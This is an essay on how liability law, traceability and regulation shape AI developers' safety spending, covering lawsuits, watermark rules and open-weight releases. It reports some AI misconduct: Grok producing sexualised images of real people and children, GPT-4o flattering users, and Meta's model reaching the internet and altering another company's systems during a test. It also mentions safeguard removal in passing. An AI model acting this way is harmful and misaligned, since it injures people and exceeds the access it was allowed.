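Suppose there is a 1% chance that criminals will use a model in a cyberattack that causes $1bn of harm if the developer offers it through an API, and a 3% chance if the weights are public. Victims can trace the attack to the model 60% of the time in the first case and 5% of the time in the second. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $6m in damages with the API and $1.5m with open weights. Publishing the weights triples the expected harm, from $10m to $30m, but cuts the developer's expected damages by three-quarters.

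A negligence rule partly offsets this incentive. If courts treat publishing the weights as careless and a well-monitored API as reasonable, the developer expects to pay nothing with the API and $1.5m with open weights. Liability then favours the API only slightly, because victims of the open-weight model still have to trace the attack before they can claim negligence. Even this advantage would disappear if courts wrongly blamed the careful API provider for a quarter of the attacks traced to it, since it would then expect to pay $1.5m too.

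Judges sometimes make causation easier to prove when the defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), which Ramakrishnan cites, Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act was careless because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happened, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. This could help a victim who knows which model the attacker used. It would help the parts firm less, because the firm can't tell which of a dozen developers to accuse.

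The main objection is that companies' commercial reasons for publishing weights may matter far more than legal damages. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats openness as a business decision. A developer that opens its model gives up usage fees, but it saves the cost of running the model for customers, gains reputation, and may qualify for legal exemptions. In the paper's analysis, developers of high-performing models generally keep them closed because they can charge for access, while those with weaker models open them at least partly so that other firms will adopt and improve them. This explanation fits the historical pattern, in which the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones, without assuming that developers worry about lawsuits.

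Amazon (2026) says it is publishing the weights of its new model, Ergo, because customers want to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. This commercial reason doesn't rule out a wish to avoid liability, which a company would be unlikely to admit publicly. But the companies facing the best-known chatbot lawsuits have kept running their chatbots as online services, so any pressure from liability to publish weights has been too weak to make them give up their subscribers.

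### When the developer sells to other companies

Many customers of an API provider are companies that build products on its model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models how one provider and several client firms would divide the work of making those products safe. The provider first chooses how much safety training to give its model, then negotiates a fee with each client. The clients add their own safety training and compete for customers. In the basic version, only the clients face fines or lose reputation after an accident.

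The provider still gains from making its model safer, because clients will pay more for a model that causes them less trouble. But it pays the whole cost of its training and gets only part of the benefit. With flat subscription fees, a provider that captures half the gain from each deal might do only a quarter of the safety training that would maximise the industry's combined profit. (The ratio is φ^(1/(1−ρ)), where φ is the provider's share of the gain and ρ measures how well its training carries over to the clients' tasks. Here both are 0.5.)

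This doesn't necessarily make the finished products less safe. As long as the clients do some training themselves, they make up for whatever the provider leaves out. But it wastes money, because every client has to repeat work the provider could have done once for all of them.

Moving existing liability from the clients to the provider changes only the fees. New liability can even reduce safety training, because training can't prevent every accident, and paying for the remaining accidents cuts into profits. According to the model's formula, when new liability doubles what the companies save by preventing accidents, they still do less safety training if the unavoidable part of the liability exceeds half the difference between the most a customer would pay for the product and what it costs to provide.

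The model has no tracing probability, but we can add one by assuming that untraced accidents cost the companies nothing. Doubling the share of accidents that investigators trace then doubles what clients save, on average, by preventing an accident. If the accident rate is inversely proportional to the amount of safety training, and the effect on profits is small, clients do about 41% more training and have about 29% fewer accidents. It makes no difference whether investigators trace an accident to the client or the provider, because the fee passes the incentive along. In the case of the woman with the painkiller, tracing the advice to the pharmacy chain might therefore be enough.

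An open-weight developer charges no fee that could pass along the incentive to invest in safety. In the theoretical model, allowing for open weights generally makes the finished products less safe, because clients no longer benefit from a provider's extra safety training. So developers could spend less on safety for open-weight models than for API-served ones, even if harms were equally traceable to both. The theoretical model covers everyday errors such as unqualified advice, not catastrophes, and it hasn't been tested against what companies actually spend.

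Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) warn in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that putting pressure only on a developer's client can make products less safe. In their model, the developer and client share the revenue from a product, and a regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both. In the simple case shown in the table, each side earns $1m for every unit of safety in the finished product and pays $1m times the square of the number of units it adds.

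| Rule | Safety added by developer | Safety added by client | Final safety | Developer's profit | Client's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | $0.75m | $0.75m |
| Client must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | $0.90m | $0.09m |
| Developer must reach 0.6 and client 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | $0.84m | $0.84m |

Requiring the client to reach a safety level of 0.9 makes the product less safe, even though it was already above that level. The developer knows the client must reach 0.9 regardless, so it stops spending on safety. Minimum standards for both companies prevent this, and in the example they also raise both companies' profits.

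*Market Incentives* finds no such backfiring, probably in part because its provider negotiates the fee after choosing how much to spend on safety, so it earns less if it skimps. In the table, the developer's share of the revenue is fixed before it makes that choice. Real contracts could resemble either model.

Laufer and colleagues study minimum standards, not lawsuits, but a negligence rule could have a similar effect if victims can trace harm only to an app's owner and not to the AI's developer. The owner would have to take reasonable care, and the developer could leave the safety work to the owner.

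### What chatbot companies changed after being sued

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI ten months later, after his death. In both cases, the family had records of the conversations that showed which chatbot was used and what it had said. The companies could dispute whether the conversations caused the deaths, but not that their products were involved.

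| | Character Technologies | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the suit | Hires a head of trust and safety and adds a pop-up with a suicide hotline | April 2025: withdraws an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. 4 August 2025: announces reminders to take breaks |
| Day of the suit | 22 October 2024: announces more protections for minors | 26 August 2025: acknowledges that safeguards can weaken in long conversations and describes plans for parental controls |
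| Following weeks | 12 December 2024: announces a separate model for teenagers, days after two more families sue | 29 September 2025: launches parental controls |
| A year later | 29 October 2025: announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s | |

Some of the changes came before the claims, and others probably took longer to prepare than the dates suggest. A company can't design a separate model for teenagers in three days. It may also know that a suit is coming, because lawyers and journalists often contact it first. Still, OpenAI launched parental controls 34 days after the Raines sued, and the case probably made them more urgent.

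Character Technologies made its most expensive change, ending open-ended conversations with teenagers, a year after Garcia sued. By then a judge had let most of her case proceed and, as Ramakrishnan notes, had held that a chatbot is a product under product liability law. More families had sued, the Federal Trade Commission was asking chatbot companies how they protected children, and senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors. The company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. There is no way to tell how much each of these contributed.

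The timelines are also weak evidence about deterrence, which should work before anyone gets hurt. Harm from either service was as traceable before the deaths as afterwards. Perhaps the companies would have taken even less care if nobody could have identified them. They may also have doubted that a court would make them pay, since nobody had yet won such a case.

### The Grok image scandal

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok edited pictures of women, and some of children, to show them in bikinis or less. It posted the images from its own public account in reply to the requests, so anyone could see which model had made an image and which user had asked for it.

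On 9 January 2026, X limited image requests to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days, and the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, California's attorney general announced an investigation, and X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. The next day, Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI over fake images of herself. The company's main changes came before her lawsuit but after governments had started to act. Weeks later, journalists could still get Grok to produce pictures of real people in revealing clothes.

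The first restriction made users easier to trace, because paying subscribers give X their payment details. X said this would help hold people who abused Grok accountable. The restriction reduced the number of people who could make the images, but didn't change what Grok would do for those who paid.

In August 2025, journalists reported that the "spicy" setting in Grok's image tool produced fake nude pictures of celebrities. The harm was just as easy to trace to xAI then, but that didn't lead the company to prevent the much larger scandal a few months later. The difference by January was that xAI risked losing access to whole countries. This fits the evidence from Texas oil wells and American factories, where identifiable producers took more care when they had more to lose.

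Makers of open-weight image models rarely face such direct pressure, because their models don't post pictures under the developer's name. Casper and colleagues reviewed six image and video models, most of them linked to deepfakes. Only two came with reports that mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, and none of the reports mentioned any of the other four kinds of safeguard in the review. This is consistent with developers taking less care when harms are hard to trace to them, though the Grok case shows that traceability doesn't guarantee much care.

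### What developers publish about their safety tests

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, released in August 2025, is the clearest counterexample to the prediction. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI delayed the release for extra safety testing. It retrained the model to perform malicious tasks to see how dangerous attackers could make it. It published the weights after concluding that gpt-oss wasn't substantially more dangerous than models already available.

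OpenAI spent money on the delay and the experiments even though harms from gpt-oss are hard to trace, which should have discouraged the spending. One possible reason is that OpenAI sells other products under the same name, and a newspaper can damage that name with far weaker evidence than a court would need. The tests would also help OpenAI defend itself if somebody traced a harm to gpt-oss and accused the company of negligence. Ramakrishnan cautions against assuming that AI companies act only out of narrow self-interest, so some of the testing may reflect concern about the risks.

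Most other open-weight developers reported less. For six of the ten language model families in Casper and colleagues' review, developers at least briefly described how they had selected training data for safety. Only gpt-oss's developer reported testing what happens when somebody tampers with the model. No developer reported training a model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. The review covers only what developers reported, so some may have done more.

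Closed models from the leading developers usually come with long safety reports, but comparing closed and open-weight models directly would be misleading. Outsiders can't freely alter a closed model, so its developer has less need to test for tampering. Some large companies also don't publish their tests. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

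Amazon's models should allow a better comparison. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) tested Nova Premier, which Amazon serves to customers without publishing its weights, under the company's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* for checking its most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. They examined whether the model could help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking or automated AI research. They used automated tests, experts who tried to get dangerous answers out of the model, and studies of how much it helped people.

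Amazon, which also developed Nova Premier, released Ergo on 1 December 2026. It has the same assets and faces the same courts for both models. If traceability drives testing, Amazon should have tested Ergo less thoroughly than Nova Premier, even though Ergo is newer and can carry out long tasks without supervision. The launch announcement reports coding scores, speed and cost, but companies often publish risk tests separately, so it is weak evidence of how thoroughly Amazon tested Ergo. If Amazon tested both models equally thoroughly, it would be a counterexample, like OpenAI.

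The evidence on Ergo's open-weight competitors is older and less direct. According to Özcan and colleagues, by mid-2025 Mistral, the French developer of Mistral Large 4, had published only a framework for moderating what users type, and no further tests of its models' capabilities, though it may have done more since. The cloud company Ubicloud tested Kimi K2.6, an earlier relative of the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and two other open-weight models. All three did worse on safety than Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, partly because they wrote forbidden material in their visible reasoning even when they refused to give it in their final answers. These tests measure the models' behavior, which depends on the developers' skill as well as their spending.

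### Other explanations for the gap

Even if open-weight developers do spend less on safety, they differ from API providers in many other ways.

One difference between developers is how much money they have to lose. Ramakrishnan describes a developer with $5bn in assets whose model might cause a $200bn catastrophe. For each safety programme, the table shows the programme's cost plus the developer's expected losses, assuming strict liability and perfect tracing. The last column shows the same total for a developer that could pay the full $200bn.

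| Safety programme | Programme's cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total for developer with $5bn | Total for developer that can pay in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $4,000m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2,010m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

The smaller developer chooses the basic programme, and the richer one chooses the comprehensive programme. Each would make the same choice at any tracing probability above about 0.2. Two developers can therefore be equally traceable and still spend very different amounts on safety.

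Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule would give the smaller developer a reason to choose the advanced or comprehensive programme, because a careful developer might escape liability altogether. With these numbers, the argument holds only for the advanced programme. If courts required that programme, the developer could avoid all liability for $50m, less than the $60m the basic programme would cost it in total. If courts required the comprehensive programme, the developer would rather pay for the basic one and risk bankruptcy.

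Revenue also matters, since usage fees help pay for testing and a company that gives its model away has to find the money elsewhere. Capability matters too, because a company that publishes only its weaker models may reasonably test them less. The capability explanation is becoming less convincing as the gap between open and closed models narrows. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo completed 65% of tasks and Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85%, but on a public test called DeepSWE, Ergo was slightly ahead, with 74% to 71%.

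Many leading open-weight developers are in China, where an American victim would struggle to collect damages even with perfect evidence. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models about as capable as OpenAI's gpt-oss within weeks of its release, without publishing comparable tests. Like OpenAI, they couldn't watch what people did with their models, so open weights alone can't explain the difference. It could reflect the reach of American courts, the attention OpenAI gets from journalists, or different habits about what to publish.

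Regulation also varies by region. The European Union's voluntary code of practice recommends the same core safety measures before release whether or not developers publish the weights. Chinese rules on generative AI also cover both kinds of model, but Özcan and colleagues describe them as focusing more on matters such as content control than on the special risks of advanced AI. A European developer might therefore test an open-weight model because of the code, and a Chinese developer might concentrate on preventing forbidden political content, even if neither expected anyone to trace a cyberattack to it.

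### How a study could isolate tracing

No published study appears to separate the effect of tracing from these other influences on AI developers. A study could do so if some harms became easier to trace while others didn't. Suppose a new forensic method could identify which model had made a fake image, but malicious code remained as hard to trace as before. Researchers could take companies whose models produce both images and code, and compare how much each spent on preventing the two kinds of misuse before and after the method became available. A company's size, country and total revenue would affect both kinds of spending, so they would be unlikely to explain a rise in only one. Liability rules would have to stay the same throughout.

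Harms that were already easy to trace, such as bad advice from a chatbot, would be a useful check. If developers also spent more on preventing those, the cause would probably be something broader than traceability, such as public concern about AI. Akey and Appel used air pollution as a similar check in their study of factories.

Companies would have to give researchers confidential figures for staff time, computing costs and release delays. Outside testers could also try the same attacks on each new model, because a company can relabel its spending more easily than it can fake a model's resistance to misuse. Researchers should focus on what companies did before any harm occurred, so that they don't mistake repairs after a scandal for deterrence.

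Such a study would face two serious problems. It could easily miss a moderate effect, because only a few dozen companies make advanced models. It could also mistake the effect of a scandal for the effect of traceability. A scandal like Grok's may lead people to develop a method for tracing fake images, but it would also make companies spend more on image safety even without that method.

An experiment would avoid the second problem. A forensic laboratory could randomly choose half of the popular open-weight model families, build a public service that recognises their outputs and altered copies, and tell the developers which families it covers. Researchers would then compare how much safety work developers put into the next releases of covered and uncovered families. Developers may doubt that the service works until it has identified a model in a real case, so the experiment might have to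 run for several years.

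## Which laws could give developers reason to prevent harms that are hard to trace?

Even without such a study, governments have passed some laws that make harms easier to trace and others that let victims win lawsuits with weaker proof. Legal scholars have also proposed higher damages and compulsory insurance. Other laws require developers to do safety work before release, when there is no harm to trace yet. That approach looks the most promising for attacks like the one on the parts firm, although legislators have so far aimed it mainly at catastrophes.

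### Marking what a model makes

The EU and California now require AI companies to put a machine-readable mark in what their models produce.

| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Images, audio, video and text | Images, audio and video |
| Start date | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for those already on the market | 2 August 2026 for systems with over a million monthly users, 30 September 2026 for smaller ones |
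| What the mark must show | That the content is artificial | The provider, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier |

The EU dates are from Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes California's original law. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes SB 1000, the amendment that extended the law to smaller systems.

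The EU's mark helps people notice a fake but need not lead them to its maker. California's mark identifies the provider but generally not the user, because the free tool that reads the marks can't reveal personal information without the user's consent. SB 1000 also stops providers from requiring personal information for access unless they strictly need it to comply with the law. Read literally, that would prevent a provider from asking image users to identify themselves, even though identification would help trace people who abuse the model. The law therefore improves tracing to the developer but may make tracing to the user harder.

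Only state and local officials can enforce California's law. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, so a violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8m. A large AI company could easily afford that, but it would ruin a hobbyist. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself can't sue under this law over a missing mark. If the image does have a mark, she could use it as evidence in another claim, but it shouldn't be her only evidence. *SB 1000 (Becker)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) quotes the senator who wrote the bill, who concedes that some marks don't survive file compression and that others can be spoofed, which could point to the wrong developer.

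Open-weight models fit these rules badly. The blog post *SB 1000*, written while the bill was pending, points out that anyone who uploads a retrained image model to a public website becomes a provider under the law. The law requires a mark that is extremely difficult to remove, but only where technically feasible, and people who have the weights can remove the mark. The post argues that the law therefore either excuses open-weight developers altogether or makes publishing such weights illegal, and that the text doesn't settle which. A court might also require developers to build in a mark without holding them responsible when others remove it.

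If a provider learns that an identifiable licensee has disabled the mark, it has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee, who then has 96 hours to fix the model or stop using it. But the provider has no duty to look for such changes. Similarly, the California Legislature's *AB-853 California AI Transparency Act* (2025) bars websites that host weights from "knowingly" offering a model that doesn't add marks, starting in January 2027. Both rules give companies some reason not to find out whether a model adds marks, just as liability gives companies some reason not to test chemicals for harm.

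The parts firm gets little from any of this. California's law doesn't cover text, and the EU's mark need not name the model.

### Logs and incident reports

Laws can also require companies to keep or share records. The EU's AI Act will require automatic logs from systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, but ordinary chatbots mostly fall outside that class. Requiring logs works better if a company loses something by not having them. Under EU product liability law, a court now presumes that a product was defective if it lacks logs that the law requires.

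California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, starting in January 2027. Such reports could reveal harms whose victims don't know that AI was involved.

The attack on the parts firm wouldn't qualify as a reportable incident in California. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) covers events such as the theft of a model's weights, if it leads to death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law limits to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1bn of property. Developers can also report only the incidents they know about, and an open-weight developer may learn of an attack only from the news, or not at all. California exempts the reports from public-records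 requests, so even a report about the model used in the attack might not reach the victim's lawyer.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products, including software such as AI that people use over a network. Victims can't rely on a directive against a private company until their country has written it into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, which covers events up to at least July 2026, lists only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished doing so.

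Suppose the woman with the painkiller lives in one of those countries and the chatbot is new enough for the directive to apply. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the company has to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. If it refuses, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. Once she has established a defect, the court also presumes that it caused her injury if such defects typically cause that kind of injury.

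Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes it, though the company can try to rebut the presumption. According to the preamble, she doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to get this help.

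She might still lose because another line in the preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court applied a similar principle to an Austrian newspaper that had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader was hurt, but the court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A court could well decide differently about a chatbot because it is software, but the directive leaves room to argue that a chatbot's advice is only information.

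Two of its other rules deal directly with tracing. If a victim can't find a responsible company in the EU, she can ask the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that can't do so within a month becomes liable itself, which gives it a strong reason to keep records. The other rule starts the three-year deadline for suing only once the victim knows, or should know, whom to sue. A separate limit, normally ten years after the product reached the market, applies even if she never finds out who that is.

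The parts firm can't claim under the directive, because only individuals can. They can claim for injuries, for damage to property unless they use it only for work, and for lost data if they don't use it for work at all. A family whose photographs the same malware destroyed could claim, and the criminal's involvement wouldn't reduce the developer's liability for a defective model. But the family would first have to establish which model wrote the malware. The presumptions help claimants connect a known product to a harm, but they don't help identify which of a dozen possible products was involved.

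Liability for open-weight models depends largely on whether the developer acts commercially. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a university that publishes a model for research would probably be exempt. If a pharmacy chain built an app on the university's model, the chain would be liable for defects in the model, but the university wouldn't. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its other services looks more commercial, even if the download is free. The preamble doesn't treat publication on an open website as commercial in itself, so courts will have to decide which releases count as commercial.

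A commercial open-weight developer may also escape liability by proving that a defect probably didn't exist when it released the model. Someone else who substantially changes the model and puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. An API provider has a harder time using the defence that a defect arose after release, because it still controls the model and remains responsible for its updates. This difference is fair because the provider can fix problems and the open-weight developer often can't, but it also lets a developer reduce its liability by giving up control.

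The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 as a companion to the product rules, would have let companies as well as people bring claims based on carelessness, so the parts firm could have used it. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a developer's carelessness had led to its AI system's output. The victim would still have had to show that the output caused the damage, which the parts firm can't do for any particular model. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Apart from the product rules, liability for AI therefore remains mostly a matter for national law, as Chambers and Partners' *The EU's approach to AI liability* explains.

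### When any of several companies could be responsible

American courts have sometimes helped victims who can't tell which of several defendants hurt them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. California's highest court made each shooter liable unless he could prove that he hadn't fired it.

Judith Sindell's lawyers wanted the same rule for DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. Her mother had taken it while pregnant, and Sindell later developed a tumour. By then nobody could establish who had made the pills, because about 200 companies had produced DES from the same formula and pharmacists often used whichever brand they had in stock. The court thought it unfair to make any one company disprove its involvement when the real manufacturer might not be among the defendants. Instead, *Sindell*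 (1980) let her sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay according to its market share unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills.

New York went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). A company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy had to pay a share of a victim's damages equal to its share of the national market, even if it could prove that the victim had taken another company's pill. The court wanted each company to pay for the risk it had created for the public as a whole. The rule doesn't require tracing the harm to a particular producer.

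Other states rejected market-share liability even for DES, and courts have seldom extended it to other products. One exception involved MTBE, a petrol additive that polluted groundwater in New Hampshire. Petrol from different companies mixes in shared tanks and pipelines, so the state couldn't trace the pollution to one supplier. A jury put the total damages at about $816m and ExxonMobil's share of the market at about 29%, so the company had to pay $236m. The state's highest court upheld the award in 2015.

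Guns are a closer parallel to AI models, because the harm comes from criminals. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court refused to apply market-share liability to handgun makers. The court reasoned that guns aren't identical and that the companies didn't all market them in the same way.

AI models differ from one another at least as much as guns do, and two models of similar ability may respond very differently to a request for malware. Nobody has good figures for how much each model is used, since one person may download a model and never open it while another makes a thousand copies. Dividing damages by downloads would also make the developer of a popular model with strong safeguards pay more than the developer of an obscure model with none.

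Courts could adjust for these differences by weighting each developer's share by how dangerous its model is. For example, if only three models could have written the parts firm's malware, testers could measure how often each one writes similar malware when asked.

| Model | Share of downloads | Requests for malware it fulfils | Share of damages, weighted by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2% | 8% |
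| B | 30% | 10% | 25% |
| C | 20% | 40% | 67% |

If C's developer improves its safeguards so that C fulfils only 10% of such requests, the share it pays falls to 33%. Under a rule based on downloads alone, it would pay 20% either way and gain much less from the improvement. Testers would have to try to remove the safeguards, because otherwise developers could lower their shares with refusals that users can remove in five minutes.

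This has some precedent in *Collins v. Eli Lilly* (1984), another DES case. Wisconsin's highest court let juries divide damages according to several factors, including whether a company had tested the drug, warned of its dangers or tried to reduce them. The state's legislature has since restricted the approach. A court would also need authority over most of the developers likely to have caused the harm, and several of the leading open-weight developers are in China.

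Ramakrishnan instead proposes making carelessness easier to prove once the model is known. If a model does something close to a crime, or plainly fails to perform as safely as people may expect, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan would also let victims recover some purely financial and emotional losses. These changes would help the consumer whom a sales agent defrauded, but not the parts firm.

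### Higher damages and compulsory insurance

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a smaller AI accident shows that a developer risked a catastrophe. He would charge developers for the risk itself because no company could pay for a $1 trillion disaster and no insurer would cover it.

Suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the $1 trillion disaster, for an expected loss of $100m. The same flaw has a 1% chance of causing a $50m accident for which victims can sue. If courts make the developer pay an extra $10bn for the smaller accident, its expected payment rises by $100m, which equals the expected loss from the disaster.

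The same idea could work for harms that are hard to trace if they share a cause with harms that are easy to trace. If an API-served model and an open-weight one have the same weak safeguards against being used for hacking, extra damages for attacks that used the API would encourage the developer to fix both models. Extra damages for bad medical advice wouldn't encourage that fix, because making a chatbot more accurate about painkillers doesn't stop it from writing malware.

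The smaller accident has to be traceable, though. If victims could trace it only 5% of the time, the extra damages would have to be $200bn, which would bankrupt most developers. American courts would also resist much smaller awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and $10bn in extra damages would be 200 times the $50m in compensation. Most states also reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct. Legislators could change these state rules, but not the constitutional limit applied in *State Farm*.

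Weil combines this proposal with strict liability and compulsory insurance. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that others have proposed insurance specifically for catastrophes that result from publishing a model's weights. A developer would start paying for its risks at once, as the Texas drillers did. But insurers usually want to cap their payouts, and they have little experience to draw on when pricing AI disasters. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that some researchers think people overstate how well insurers monitor their customers.

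Insurance also does little about poor tracing. In the earlier example of an open-weight model, an insurer would base its premium on the $1.5m in expected damages, not the $30m in expected harm. Texas could rely on bonds because it already knew who operated each well.

A shared fund could pay victims who know that an AI model was involved but not which one. The nuclear industry has something similar for harms that are easy to trace. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American reactor owners must buy insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, they all contribute, whoever caused it. The EU's new directive also lets countries set up compensation schemes for cases in which nobody can be held liable. A flat fee would compensate victims of AI harms without giving each developer more reason to prevent them, so the fund would have to charge safer developers less.

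### Duties before release

Regulators don't need to trace a harm if they can check what a developer did before releasing its model. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law of this kind for the largest developers. California's SB 53 sets "commonsense guardrails" for the most advanced models, according to the Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). It requires developers with more than $500m in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and will be the first state law to require yearly independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028.

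SB 53 also applies to open-weight models, because its definition of deployment includes letting others copy or modify a model. But it covers only models trained with an enormous amount of computing power, and smaller companies have lighter duties. Many of the models the parts firm's attacker could have used would fall outside it.

The developer also writes its own framework, so it can promise little and still comply. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after industry lobbying, dropping safety and liability provisions. Fines under SB 53 can reach $1m per violation. In the earlier example, the advanced safety programme cost $40m more than the basic one, so a $1m fine alone wouldn't change the developer's choice. A violation could cost more if a victim later sued, since courts often treat breaking a safety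 law as strong evidence of negligence, but somebody would again have to trace the harm.

Audits could make the frameworks matter more, because an auditor can find a missing test before anyone is hurt. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes two new California laws that establish a framework for independent AI audits. A third law, on companion chatbots, requires child-safety audits and lets families sue if a violation harms a child. Those families usually have records of the conversations, so legislators have given the clearest right to sue to victims whose harms are already easy to trace.

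The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) comes closer to requiring a particular level of safety for a harm that is hard to trace. It prohibits companies from marketing AI systems made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or sexual images of children. It also bans systems that can foreseeably produce such images if they lack reasonable safeguards. Its preamble mentions removing dangerous training data and teaching a model to refuse, both of which a developer can do before publishing weights. Safeguards must withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them that need no significant technical modification of the model. When people bypass them anyway, the corrections regulators can expect depend on how the developer released the model.

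A regulator can check an open-weight model's safeguards by downloading it, even if nobody can trace the images that people later make with it.

The US federal government's approach is much looser. In August 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) described a new voluntary safety review of AI models, about which the government had published little. The review apparently left out open-weight models, partly because of lobbying by the chipmaker Nvidia and a group representing smaller technology companies. According to WilmerHale, leading AI executives met President Trump in late September and endorsed a federal policy that favours self-regulation.

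MacCarthy uses Meta to show why the apparent exclusion of open-weight models from review makes little sense. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, which would have exempted it from review under the exclusion. If anything, review matters more for the open version, because Meta can't withdraw the weights once they are published.

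### Should developers who give models away be liable?

Some defenders of open models think their developers deserve protection from lawsuits because they give the public something useful. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) traces this idea to charitable immunity, an old rule that shielded charities, including hospitals, from lawsuits by people they had carelessly injured. American courts have largely abandoned the rule. A hospital that treats patients for free still has to sterilise its instruments, and Choi argues that a developer that gives away a model should likewise have to take due care. This wouldn't make developers liable for everything people do with their models.

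Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es) that responsibility should fall on whoever controlled each decision. The developer would be responsible for testing and the decision to release, whoever builds a product on the model for its permissions, and the user for deliberate misuse. Buytaert thinks a government should block a release only if the model would make a catastrophe much easier and the block would meaningfully reduce that danger. By July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model was that dangerous, but expected that one eventually would be.

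*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that liability for other people's changes would burden open developers much more than closed ones, because open developers can't monitor or suspend the people who change their models. If that liability stopped companies from publishing strong models, hospitals and small businesses would lose the ability to inspect a model, adapt it and run it without sharing their data.

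This is a serious drawback, and strict liability would leave much of it out of developers' calculations. Suppose a model earns its developer $10m, saves the public $100m and causes $30m of expected harm. Under strict liability with perfect tracing, the developer would expect to pay $30m in damages to earn $10m, so it wouldn't release the model, even though releasing it would leave society $80m better off. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly for this reason, since a court can consider a model's benefits when deciding whether releasing it was reasonable.

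The case for openness is weaker as an objection to testing. Opponents of testing argue that it's pointless because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards. MacCarthy replies that retraining can also remove a closed model's safeguards, and that websites and cloud companies could block a model that failed. A determined criminal would probably still find a copy. But a test can also show that a model is too dangerous to publish even with safeguards, and that result is useful only before release. Even the AI Frontiers commentary accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations and a documented release decision.

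The harder disagreement is over who should be liable when someone strips the safeguards from a carefully tested model and a criminal uses the result. Blaming the person who altered the model seems fair, but a rule that moves all the liability to them would usually leave nobody to pay, because that person is often anonymous and even harder for investigators to identify than the original developer. The rule would also give the developer no reason to make the safeguards harder to remove, which it can do only before it publishes the weights.
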